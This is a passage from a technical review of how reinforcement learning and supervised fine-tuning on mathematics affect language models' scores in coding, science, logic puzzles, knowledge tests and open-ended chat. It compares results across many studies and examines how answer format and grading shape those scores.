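Scores fell in all six runs on MBPP and in five on HumanEval. Average scores on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1% for the pretrained model after training on DeepScaleR and from 20.8% to 27.3% for the instruction-trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that mathematics training helps with puzzles and often harms coding, and suggested that the two call for different kinds of reasoning.

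The researchers' own figures suggest that answer format, rather than lost programming skill, explains at least part of the drop on MBPP. After training on DeepScaleR, the pretrained model gained 12 points on HumanEval but lost 26 on MBPP, although both tests consist of short Python exercises. A real loss of programming skill would probably have lowered both scores. The researchers put three worked examples before each MBPP problem but none before the HumanEval problems.

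Li and colleagues also measured how much the prompt's wording matters, using models they had trained on logic puzzles. They tested each model with three templates, the fixed text that surrounds each question. The model derived from the pretrained version scored 3.0% on MBPP with a nearly blank template, 51.8% with the template used in its training, and 64.4% with the template that Qwen's chat models normally use. It had scored 64.8% before any RL, so the chat template recovered nearly all of the 13 points it appeared to lose under the training template. Li and colleagues did not repeat this check on the mathematics-trained models, so it is uncertain how much of those models' losses came from narrower ability rather than from the prompt.

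### Why the results disagree

Neither model size nor a lack of distillation before RL can explain the disagreement. Chen's and Chaabane's 7-billion-parameter models both gained in programming, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and the pretrained Qwen3 model that Huan and colleagues trained by RL both improved without distillation. Starting from an instruction-trained model seems to prevent the largest losses. Training on Countdown lowered the scores of Li's pretrained model on the two coding tests by an average of 38 points, but those of the instruction-trained model by only 2.

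The choice of test probably matters more. LiveCodeBench contains contest problems, many of them hard, where longer and more careful reasoning can help. HumanEval and MBPP contain short exercises that these models can mostly solve already, so scores have less room to rise and more room to fall. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After all of its RL, including the programming stage, their 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 points on version 5 of LiveCodeBench but only 1.8 on EvalPlus, which checks solutions to HumanEval and MBPP against many more test cases.

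Li's training was also shorter and narrower. It used 10,000 problems per dataset and capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, whereas Chen's used 49,000 problems and allowed up to 24,000 tokens. Countdown has only one kind of puzzle and one kind of answer, and it did by far the most harm to the pretrained model. Mixing it with DeepScaleR reduced the average coding loss to 3 points. Adding programming problems to that mix removed the loss, and the resulting model averaged 75.1% on the two coding tests, compared with 74.0% for a model trained on programming alone.

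Li and colleagues did not test their models on LiveCodeBench, so the effect of their choice of test cannot be separated from the effect of their training. The positive results still deserve more weight because they come from four independent groups that used larger and more varied sets of mathematics problems. They were also measured on harder programming tasks, where a formatting accident is less likely to produce a steady gain.

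### Which programming problems improve

Two groups have sorted the test problems to find out where the programming gain comes from. Chen and colleagues sorted LiveCodeBench by topic, using human-assigned tags for the problems from the contest site LeetCode and OpenAI's o4-mini to tag the rest. RL on mathematics raised accuracy on every topic, most of all on problems tagged as mathematics, counting or combinatorics. Topics that depend more on writing the program correctly, such as simulation, text handling and graphs, gained considerably more from the later programming stage.

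This suggests that some of the transfer comes from the mathematics in programming problems. A contest problem may ask how many ways some objects can be arranged under a rule, and once the contestant has found the formula, the program takes only a few lines. A model that has improved at counting problems will score better on a programming test even if its programming hasn't improved.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, dispute that explanation. They trained models by RL on either 51,800 mathematics problems or 6,753 programming problems, and each kind of training improved performance on the other subject. Gains on individual problems were more closely related to difficulty than to topic, and tended to be largest on problems the starting model already solved fairly often. When they read the answers to problems that had improved, they found no knowledge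 that was missing from the starting model's answers, but the working was better organised, handled edge cases more carefully, and was less likely to end in a conclusion that contradicted its earlier steps.

The two accounts are closer than Liu and colleagues suggest. Chen's team reported gains on all topics and said only that the mathematical ones gained most, but Liu's team describes Chen's team as crediting the gain mainly to mathematical topics. Both patterns could hold at once, and neither group sorted the problems by topic and difficulty together.

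Arithmetic also partly explains the difficulty pattern. If RL tripled a model's odds of solving every problem, a problem it solved half the time would go from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 points, while one it solved 5% of the time would go to about 14%, a gain of 9. An equal improvement in odds would therefore produce the largest gains in percentage points on problems of medium difficulty. This makes the pattern weak evidence about what the model learned, though it doesn't support the topic explanation.

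Chen and colleagues' own problem-by-problem comparison seems to suggest the opposite. Their finished model made large gains on problems that the distilled 7-billion-parameter model had solved less than 20% of the time, and it solved 30 problems on version 5 that the distilled model had failed in all 64 attempts. But the finished model had also trained on programming, so these gains can't count as transfer from mathematics.

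If training on mathematics improves programming because programming problems contain mathematics, the gain should shrink on ordinary software, which contains little mathematics. If it improves programming by making the model work more carefully and consistently, the gain should appear wherever a model has the necessary knowledge but uses it unreliably, which would include much ordinary software.

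### Whether transfer runs equally in both directions

Several of these groups report that mathematics helps programming more than programming helps mathematics. Chaabane and colleagues found this for both RL and SFT. In SFT, a mixture of mostly mathematics worked better than a balanced mixture or one centred on code.

*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry on a different task. The researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to read up to 16 proposed solutions to a problem and pick a correct one. One copy was trained on mathematics problems and another on programming problems. The copy trained on mathematics became almost as good at choosing programs as the copy trained on programming, but training on programming did not transfer as well to mathematics.

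Another comparison comes from *ROSS* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a paper about reusing old training attempts. Before testing their method, the team ran RL separately on mathematics and on programming with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger and newer model than most of the others.

The table shows the gains over the starting model, in percentage points, for the four paired experiments. For Toshniwal's experiment, the baseline is the untrained model's choices among solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote, and the mathematics figures are averages over three competitions.

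| Experiment | Gain in programming from mathematics RL | Gain in programming from programming RL | Gain in mathematics from programming RL | Gain in mathematics from mathematics RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral*, 24B | 15.6 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 30.3 |
| Chaabane and colleagues, 7B | 4.0 | 6.2 | −0.4 | 3.5 |
| Toshniwal and colleagues, 1.7B (choosing solutions) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 13.9 |
| *ROSS*, 35B | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

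RL on mathematics produced 63% to 82% of the programming gain from training directly on programming. RL on programming produced 0% to 58% of the mathematics gain from training directly on mathematics. Relative to direct training, mathematics therefore transferred better in all four rows. In raw points, however, programming-to-mathematics transfer was larger in both Mistral's experiment and Toshniwal's, because RL raises mathematics scores more than programming scores.

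The evidence is also uneven. In the 35-billion-parameter model, transfer is nearly equal in the two directions, at 63% and 58%, and the gains are so small that a little noise could reverse their order. Toshniwal's programming gains are also small, around two points, with a spread of up to a point between repeated runs. Li and colleagues saw the opposite asymmetry in their instruction-trained model. RL on programming raised its MATH-500 score from 69.0% to 72.0%, almost as much as DeepScaleR did, while RL on mathematics lowered its coding scores. Their pretrained model lost almost 6 points on MATH-500 after RL on programming, which they traced partly to answers in a form the grader could not read.

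Where the asymmetry does appear, the quality of the rewards may explain it better than the nature of the two subjects. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that a program can pass a limited set of tests and still contain a bug, or fail because of a formatting problem, whereas software can check a mathematical answer much more exactly. Chen and colleagues deliberately added flawed problems to their programming data. The model's accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training when the tests let wrong programs pass, and stopped improving early when the tests might reject correct ones.

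Careful filtering also tends to leave fewer programming problems than mathematics problems. Chen's team had about six times as many mathematics problems as programming problems, and Liu's team had almost eight times as many. Mistral's two sets were nearly equal in size, and its model trained only on programming made a large gain in mathematics. The asymmetry might therefore shrink with more programming problems and better tests.

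The clearest counterexample used a different kind of programming task. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a given program will output, which they call code reasoning. The model works through the program block by block and writes down the value of every variable after each one. In the RL stage, the model earns reward for each correct block before its first mistake, and for the final answer only if the whole trace is right. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model, on 9,142 examples built from 651 functions, using half for SFT on traces written by a larger model and half for RL.

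After training on code with no mathematics in the data, the model's average over five mathematics tests rose from 43.3% to 48.6%, while its average on writing programs rose only from 72.2% to 72.4%. This suggests that training on code can improve mathematics more than programming.

The size of the mathematics gain is doubtful. Most of it comes from two tests. On AIME 2024 the model went from 13.3% to 23.3%, or three more questions out of 30. On the MATH dataset it rose from 55.6% to 68.2%, but on MATH-500, a sample of the same dataset, it started at about 67% and gained at most three points. Results on the two should not differ by that much, so prompting or answer format probably accounts for some of the larger gain. Qin and colleagues also did not separate the effect of SFT from that of RL on the mathematics tests.

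A modest real gain would still make sense, because tracing the values of variables through a program is more like solving a mathematics problem than designing a program. It takes many small, exact steps, and one mistake ruins the answer.

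## Experiments that train on mathematics and test on science, logic, knowledge and open-ended requests

Programming is close to mathematics, so a gain in programming is weak evidence about more distant tasks. If RL on mathematics teaches a model to work more carefully in general, as Liu and colleagues think, its scores in science, law and logic should also rise. Several groups have looked for such gains by training copies of one model on different subjects and testing every copy on all of them. Some groups also trained copies on material with little or no mathematics, such as chat requests and games. Comparing these copies with those trained on mathematics shows how much of the gain depends on the training subject.

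### Medicine, law and finance

After their audit of released models, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small distilled model that three of the audit's mathematics-only models had started from. Each copy received one pass of GRPO over 40,000 problems in a single domain, either mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive reasoning. The researchers used another model to filter mathematics, code and simple recall questions out of the knowledge-intensive set.

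The mathematics-trained copy gained 3.13 points on mathematics and lost 1.81 on the other two domains pooled. The loss came from the knowledge tests, mostly from one of them. The copy improved on six of the seven programming tests, including LiveCodeBench, where it rose from 17.5% to 20.3% while the programming-trained copy fell to 15.8%.

| Test (% correct) | Before RL | After mathematics | After programming | After knowledge questions |
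|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (checking claims against tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

The copy trained on knowledge questions did no better than the mathematics-trained copy on any of the five tests, and it lost the most on FinBench. It had learned its training questions, since its average reward rose by 71% during the run. These 40,000 short-answer questions therefore didn't help this small model with law, medicine or finance even when they came from that domain, so the result is weak evidence that mathematics in particular fails to transfer.

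Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in the form of the reasoning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 of the test problems and GPT-4o label each step of the solutions as planning, setting up, calculating, checking and so on. They then measured how far the mix of steps differs between domains, on a scale where zero means identical. The distance was 0.18 between mathematics and code, the closest pair, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks. By that explanation, training on code should transfer to knowledge tasks worse than training on mathematics does, but the copy trained on code beat the copy trained on mathematics on three of the five knowledge tests.

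They also repeated the mathematics run for two passes over the data and tested the model every 100 steps. After 100 steps it had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47, so the gap between the two changes had grown from about 2 points to about 6. The researchers conclude that the model generalises less as it overfits to mathematics. However, almost three-quarters of the widening came from better mathematics scores, and the loss elsewhere stayed between about 1 and 1.5 points throughout the second pass.

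The two mathematics runs also disagree more than repeated runs should. The model scored 84.2% on MATH-500 before training. After one pass, it scored 87.1% in the first run and 72.6% in the second. The second run did better than the first on the easier GSM8K problems, so its low MATH-500 score is more likely due to a change in prompting or grading than to a loss of mathematical skill.

A further run by Hu and colleagues fits badly with their overall conclusion that gains from RL do not generalise. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-trained model from Meta, on the mathematics problems. It gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 on everything else, and both gains were statistically significant. They still count the run as support for their conclusion, because the gap of 5.06 points between the two gains is almost the same as the 4.94 points for the Qwen model. But the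 gap only measures how much more the training helped mathematics than other subjects. It would be about as large if mathematics had improved by fifteen points and every other subject by ten.

The 1.41-point gain is also weak evidence for transfer, because it averages very large changes in both directions. The Llama model's MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems don't teach medicine, so the training must have changed how the model approached or presented its answers.

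### Science and logic puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, ran a similar comparison on a raw pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained copies with GRPO on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. The logic set contained knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. The puzzle set mixed 36 other kinds of puzzle. The table gives the gain in percentage points between the first training step and the last.

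| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on mathematics produced a third of the gain on GPQA that training on science did. On logic and puzzles, it produced only 12% to 14% of the gain from training directly on those tasks, compared with 63% to 82% in the paired programming experiments. These results are consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that mathematics training helps with logic puzzles, but it helps much less than training on the puzzles themselves.

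The GPQA scores are less reliable than those in the other columns. Random guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored about 10% and the mathematics-trained copy scored 19.6%. Scores this low mainly reflect how often the model gives an answer that the grader can read.

Yang and colleagues then trained some copies of the model on two subjects in turn. A copy trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on logic or puzzles left the score at 37.5%, but further training on mathematics erased the gain from science, cutting the score to 25.4%, about what guessing would give. A copy trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%. The researchers say they have no detailed explanation.

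Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested for transfer across model sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They used both the pretrained and the instruction-trained versions and repeated each configuration three times. Scores on other mathematics tests rose steadily, but scores on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, barely changed at any size.

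Tan and colleagues' larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles, which involve using clues to work out, for example, the nationality and job of the person in each position. The decline was clearest at 14 billion parameters. They suspect that heavy training on mathematics damages other kinds of reasoning. The grading may also have contributed, because the model had to return its solution as a structured table between special tags, whereas its training had rewarded a single answer in a box. They did not check how many failures were due to formatting. The test had only 200 puzzles, so a drop of a few points could also be due to chance.

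### Training on something other than mathematics

RL on mathematics gives a model practice in mathematics and also exposes it to RL itself. In *Where and What to Reward?*, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, separated these two effects by keeping the training recipe fixed and varying the questions and the reward. They trained each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 passes over 5,000 prompts. The mathematics prompts came from the MATH dataset, and the web prompts were questions from many subjects, mostly scientific. The chat prompts were ordinary requests with no correct answer, such as a request for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. For mathematics and web prompts, the reward came either from checking the answer against a reference or from a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole reply. The reward model always scored the chat replies.

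| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | HumanEval (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
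| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RL on mathematics raised scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval by 24.4 points, but RL on web questions raised them by 25.7 and RL on chat by 23.8, so the gain was not specific to mathematics. The mathematics and web prompts contained almost no programming. About a quarter of the chat prompts concerned technology and computing, so some of the chat gain may come from direct practice. Chat training also raised MATH-500 scores by 7.6 points, compared with 8.2 for mathematics training, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts involved mathematics or statistics and no chat reply was ever compared with a correct answer.

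Most of the improvement also came early. A copy trained on only 1,000 chat prompts scored 83.5% on HumanEval and 76.4% on MATH-500. This fits the idea that the training mostly brings out abilities the model acquired in pretraining, since 1,000 prompts are far too few to teach programming.

Much of the apparent transfer from mathematics may therefore be an effect of RL itself. Other experiments support this reading. In Yang and colleagues' study, training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. In Hu and colleagues' study, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27.9% to 32.3% after training on knowledge questions and to 31.9% after training on mathematics.

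The training subject still matters in some cases. On the harder AIME problems, the Riverside model averaged 14.3% after training on mathematics and 11.7% after training on chat, up from 7.7%. The subject matters more for models already trained extensively in reasoning, such as Chaabane and colleagues' model, whose AIME score rose after RL on mathematics but not after RL on programming.

In the Riverside experiment, mathematics training showed no sign of transferring to science. The GPQA Diamond score was 43.4% both before and after training. However, the test is too noisy to rule out a small effect. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds ended 4 points apart, and the score of the copy trained on web questions fell from 53.5% to 38.9% between its fifth and fifteenth passes.

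*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) compared training on mathematics with an even more distant kind of training, on games. GlyphBench is a collection of more than 360 games that a model plays by reading a grid of text symbols and choosing named actions. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of the games, on 100 mathematics problems or on 100 programming problems, then tested each copy on Reasoning Gym, a set of computer-generated problems in areas such as algebra, geometry, graphs and puzzles.

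With up to about 32,000 tokens per answer, the untrained model solved 56.0% of the problems, the programming-trained copy 59.0%, the mathematics-trained copy 62.3% and the game-trained copy 63.5%. Training on games therefore improved general problem-solving at least as much as training on mathematics did, and slightly more even on the algebra problems.

The lead of games over mathematics is fragile. Mathematics did better when answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the two were statistically indistinguishable at 16,000. Each condition had a single training run. The copy of the model trained on mathematics also saw the same 100 problems repeatedly, while a game can produce a new situation each time, so the comparison probably understates how well training on a full set of mathematics problems would work.

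The gains over the untrained model are more secure, but at least some of them come from finishing more answers within the token limit. The untrained model reached the 32,000-token limit on 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained copy on 6.5%. This 16-point drop is more than twice the gain in accuracy. Training on mathematics and programming also reduced cut-off answers. The game-trained copy did not improve on recent mathematics competitions, where the limit was about twice as high. It scored 78.4%, compared with 78.6% before training.

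### Open-ended requests

The Riverside copies scored similarly in mathematics and programming but differed widely on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two tests of everyday requests, which measured how often their replies beat those of a version of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, the copy trained on mathematics with checked answers won 29.9% of comparisons, and the chat-trained copy won 61.2%. The researchers repeated the judging with a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave all the copies much lower scores but ranked them in the same order.

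Both the questions and the reward contributed to the difference. When the reward came from checking answers, AlpacaEval scores stayed at 35% or below for every subject. Switching to the reward model added 12.7 points with web questions but only 4.4 with mathematics prompts, since a competition problem leaves a model little room to write a reply that people would prefer.

Even so, the mathematics-trained copy improved on its starting point, from 4.3% to 29.9% on AlpacaEval and from 26.5% to 64.2% on Arena-Hard. The raw model could barely hold a conversation, which explains the gain more plainly than the idea that competition problems taught it to converse. It ran on until it hit the 4,096-token limit in a quarter of its Arena-Hard replies, compared with 3% after mathematics training.

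The researchers' run on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already converse, supports this explanation. Mathematics training raised its scores only from 20.8% to 23.3% on AlpacaEval and from 26.0% to 27.2% on Arena-Hard, whereas chat training raised them to 35.1% and 45.9%. DeepSeek had found much the same on a far larger scale while building R1. Mathematics training seems to add almost nothing to the conversational ability of a model that already follows instructions.

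### The answer-format objection

The same doubt applies to most of the large gains in these experiments. As with several of the released models, a score can rise just because the model has learned to present its answers as the grader expects. This is especially likely with a raw pretrained model, which has learned to continue text rather than answer questions. Any kind of RL quickly teaches it to reply cleanly, so its scores rise on every test it was failing because of how it replied, whatever subject it practised. Such a gain is limited to what the model could already do, and it is not evidence about whether mathematical skill carries over.

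Several results suggest that the effect is large:

- Qwen3-8B-Base scored 32.9% on HumanEval in the Riverside tests, far below the 58.5% of its smaller 4-billion-parameter sibling. After mathematics training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.2%.
- That model often wrote the codes for a new line and a tab as literal characters in its programs. When the Riverside researchers converted these back before grading, its score on MBPP rose from 9.8% to 43.1% with no training at all.
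- After one pass over the mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3%, and by the fifth pass it had reached 81.1%. The researchers attribute these early swings mostly to learning the format of a response.
- Yang and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 40.6% on MATH-500, against 71.6% in the Riverside tests. Their copy finished its mathematics training at 66.3%, still below the untrained model in the other laboratory.

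The Riverside researchers reply with an analysis of errors on MATH-500. A second model read each wrong answer and judged whether the reasoning or only the presentation was at fault, and the researchers checked every presentation error by hand. For the starting model, 26.6% of all answers contained faulty reasoning and 1.8% were sound but badly presented. After mathematics training, the figures were 19.6% and 0.6%. Of the 8.2 points gained, 7.0 came from fewer reasoning errors and 1.2 from better presentation. The chat-trained copy showed nearly the same split. The trained copies also solved more AIME problems than the starting model when each model had several attempts at every problem, which better presentation alone would be unlikely to achieve.

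This is a good answer for mathematics, except that the researchers counted a response as a reasoning error if it repeated itself endlessly, restated the problem or stopped before the end. A model that only learned to avoid these failures would therefore appear to reason better in their table.

The reply does not cover programming. The raw starting model already presented its mathematics well, so training had little to repair on MATH-500, where the gain was about 8 points. The gain on HumanEval was three times as large, about 24 points, and the researchers did no similar analysis of the programs. Their Llama model, which had learned to format its answers before the experiment, gained only 1.8 points on HumanEval from mathematics training, but it also gained only 3.2 on MATH-500, so the training may have done little for it. Hu and colleagues' distilled model, which could also answer properly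 from the start, gained 3.7 points on HumanEval and 2.8 on LiveCodeBench. These gains are close to the 3 to 7 points Chen and colleagues measured on LiveCodeBench with larger distilled models, and they are a better estimate of what mathematics training adds to programming than the raw model's 24 points.

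## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics

Nearly all the experiments above used RL, but a developer could also train a model on the same problems with SFT. If both methods produced the same gains outside mathematics, those gains would come from the mathematics itself. If only RL did, the training method would matter too. Many researchers believe that RL teaches a model general skills while SFT teaches it to copy, but later work supports only part of that belief.

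### The origin of the claim

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It chose from compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test.

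The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, with SFT. One copy then continued with SFT and another switched to RL, with equal amounts of computation. The table shows scores under the changed rules, measured as the share of games solved for the card game and the share of correct steps for navigation.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting point (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
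|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as a picture | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL also generalized better to new images. Training on only black cards raised the RL model's score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, the RL model completed 77.8% of routes in cities around the world, up from 16.7%, and the SFT model completed 11.1%.

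These experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Each test changed one feature of the training task, a much smaller shift than from mathematics to law or conversation. The SFT model's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation probably means that it kept giving compass directions, since a model that had only become worse at navigating would still get some turns right.

RL's gains on the changed card rule were also small, at 3 to 4 points, and they depended on letting the model try again after a checker had marked its answer. With ten tries, RL added 5.99 points on the text version of the game, but with one try it added only 0.48. Most of the mathematics training described above is closer to the one-try setting, because the model gets a single try at each problem.

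RL also relied on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the first round of SFT, the model gave rambling responses in which the checker could find no answer to reward, and no RL run improved. When they applied RL to a copy that had received too much SFT, RL could not restore its performance under the changed rule.

### The same 47,000 problems taught both ways

Huan and colleagues compared SFT and RL on mathematics. The RL model whose scores appear earlier trained on about 47,000 problems, the easier ones from the DeepScaleR collection and the harder ones from SimpleRL. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, write solutions to the same problems, and they discarded solutions with wrong final answers.

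Both SFT models started from Qwen3-14B-Base. One was trained on long solutions, which the teacher wrote in a mode that makes it reason at length before answering. The other was trained on short solutions written without that mode.

| Test (% correct) | Base model | SFT on short solutions | SFT on long solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
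| LiveCodeBench v2 | 29.7 | 23.5 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 66.1 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on long solutions taught the model almost as much mathematics as RL did, with a gap of about one question out of 30 on AIME 2024. Since both models learned the subject, comparing them is, in that respect, a fair test of how each method affects other abilities.

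Outside mathematics, the RL model and the long-solution SFT model diverged most on tests that need little reasoning. The RL model finished 38 points ahead on HaluEval, 36 ahead on MC-TACO and 28 ahead on IFEval, where RL barely changed the score and SFT lowered it by 27 points. The gap was smaller in programming, where RL raised the LiveCodeBench score by 11 points and long-solution SFT lowered it by 8. SFT on short solutions lowered the IFEval and LiveCodeBench scores by about as much, although it raised AIME 2024 by only 3 points. Long reasoning is therefore not the only cause of the losses, which can occur even when mathematics improves little.

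SFT did transfer to some reasoning tasks. On GPQA Diamond, the model trained on long solutions gained 13 points, while the RL model gained 15. On ACPBench, both SFT models scored 3 to 4 points higher than the RL model.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, looked for the reason by testing smaller skills separately. Each question in the test set they built mainly requires one of five skills: calculating, listing every case, working through a process step by step, recalling a fact or theorem, or spotting an error in reasoning. They tested the 14-billion-parameter models from Huan and colleagues and smaller models that they trained in the same way.

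The RL models improved fairly evenly across the five skills, whereas the SFT models improved a lot at one or two and fell below the base model at others. For instance, SFT roughly tripled the 4-billion-parameter model's score for spotting errors in mathematics but made it worse at listing cases and working through processes. SFT on long solutions had more even effects across the skills than SFT on short ones. Neither RL nor SFT transferred strongly to everyday tasks that need little reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter models are the same ones behind the original result, so this analysis adds detail to that result but does not independently confirm it.

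### A repetition with a second model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the experiment in October 2026 with nearly the same mathematics problems. They used Qwen3-14B-Base again and added Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already had instruction training. RL ran for 200 steps on 48,000 problems, and SFT used 40,000 long solutions by Qwen3-32B. They then tested each model on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others, including:

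- CodeContests, a set of contest programming problems
- ToolUse, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly
- WildGuardTest, which tests whether a model refuses the requests it should refuse

| Test (%) | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.7 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 82.9 |
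| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| CodeContests | 21.0 | 11.9 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 | 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

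After RL on the same mathematics, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen gained 12 points in planning and lost 8 in tool use, while Gemma lost 4 in planning and gained 9 in tool use. Qwen also lost almost 7 points on IFEval after RL, whereas Huan and colleagues had found no loss.

RL hardly improved Gemma's mathematics, so Gemma is a weak test of whether mathematical improvement transfers to other abilities. Its score rose by 2.0 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 on AIME 2024, and fell by 0.2 on OMEGA, another mathematics benchmark. Its changes outside mathematics are therefore better read as side effects of the training than as transfer of a new skill.

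The model in the Qwen run also learned much less mathematics than the one from Huan and colleagues. It reached 33.1% on AIME 2024 after 200 steps, compared with 55.7% after 140. Its gains elsewhere were smaller too, at 6 points rather than 11 on LiveCodeBench and 5 rather than 15 on GPQA Diamond. The cause is unclear, since the two recipes are nearly the same. The results are consistent with RL transferring more when the model learns more mathematics, but two runs cannot establish that.

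The SFT results varied less between the two studies. In both, Qwen rose to about 56% on GPQA Diamond after SFT and fell to about 20% on LiveCodeBench. In the repetition, SFT scored almost 9 points higher than RL on GPQA Diamond, so the slogan does not hold on at least one demanding science test. SFT also beat RL by 30 points on AIME 2024.

The base model scored 10.7% on the planning benchmark ACPBench in the original study, which is lower than guessing would yield. Cheng and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3%, and RL raised that score by 12 points and SFT by 8. Mathematics training therefore seems to have helped Qwen with planning questions, but by far less than the 55 points the original figures imply.

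For Qwen only, the researchers also ran RL on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. CodeContests rose to 30.2% and AIME 2024 to 46.2%, both well above the mathematics-only run. But IFEval fell further, to 56.7%, and ToolUse to 20.6%.

### How much of the loss is forgetting

Some of the SFT scores are too low for forgetting to explain. In the repetition, both SFT models scored zero on HaluEval and on a test of scientific knowledge, where their base models scored between 36% and 61%. As with the released models that scored below chance, the more likely cause is that the grader could not parse the answers, or that the models reasoned for so long that they never reached one. On the science, tool-use and safety tests, the researchers cut off each reply at 4,096 tokens, which leaves little room for a model that has learned to reason at length.

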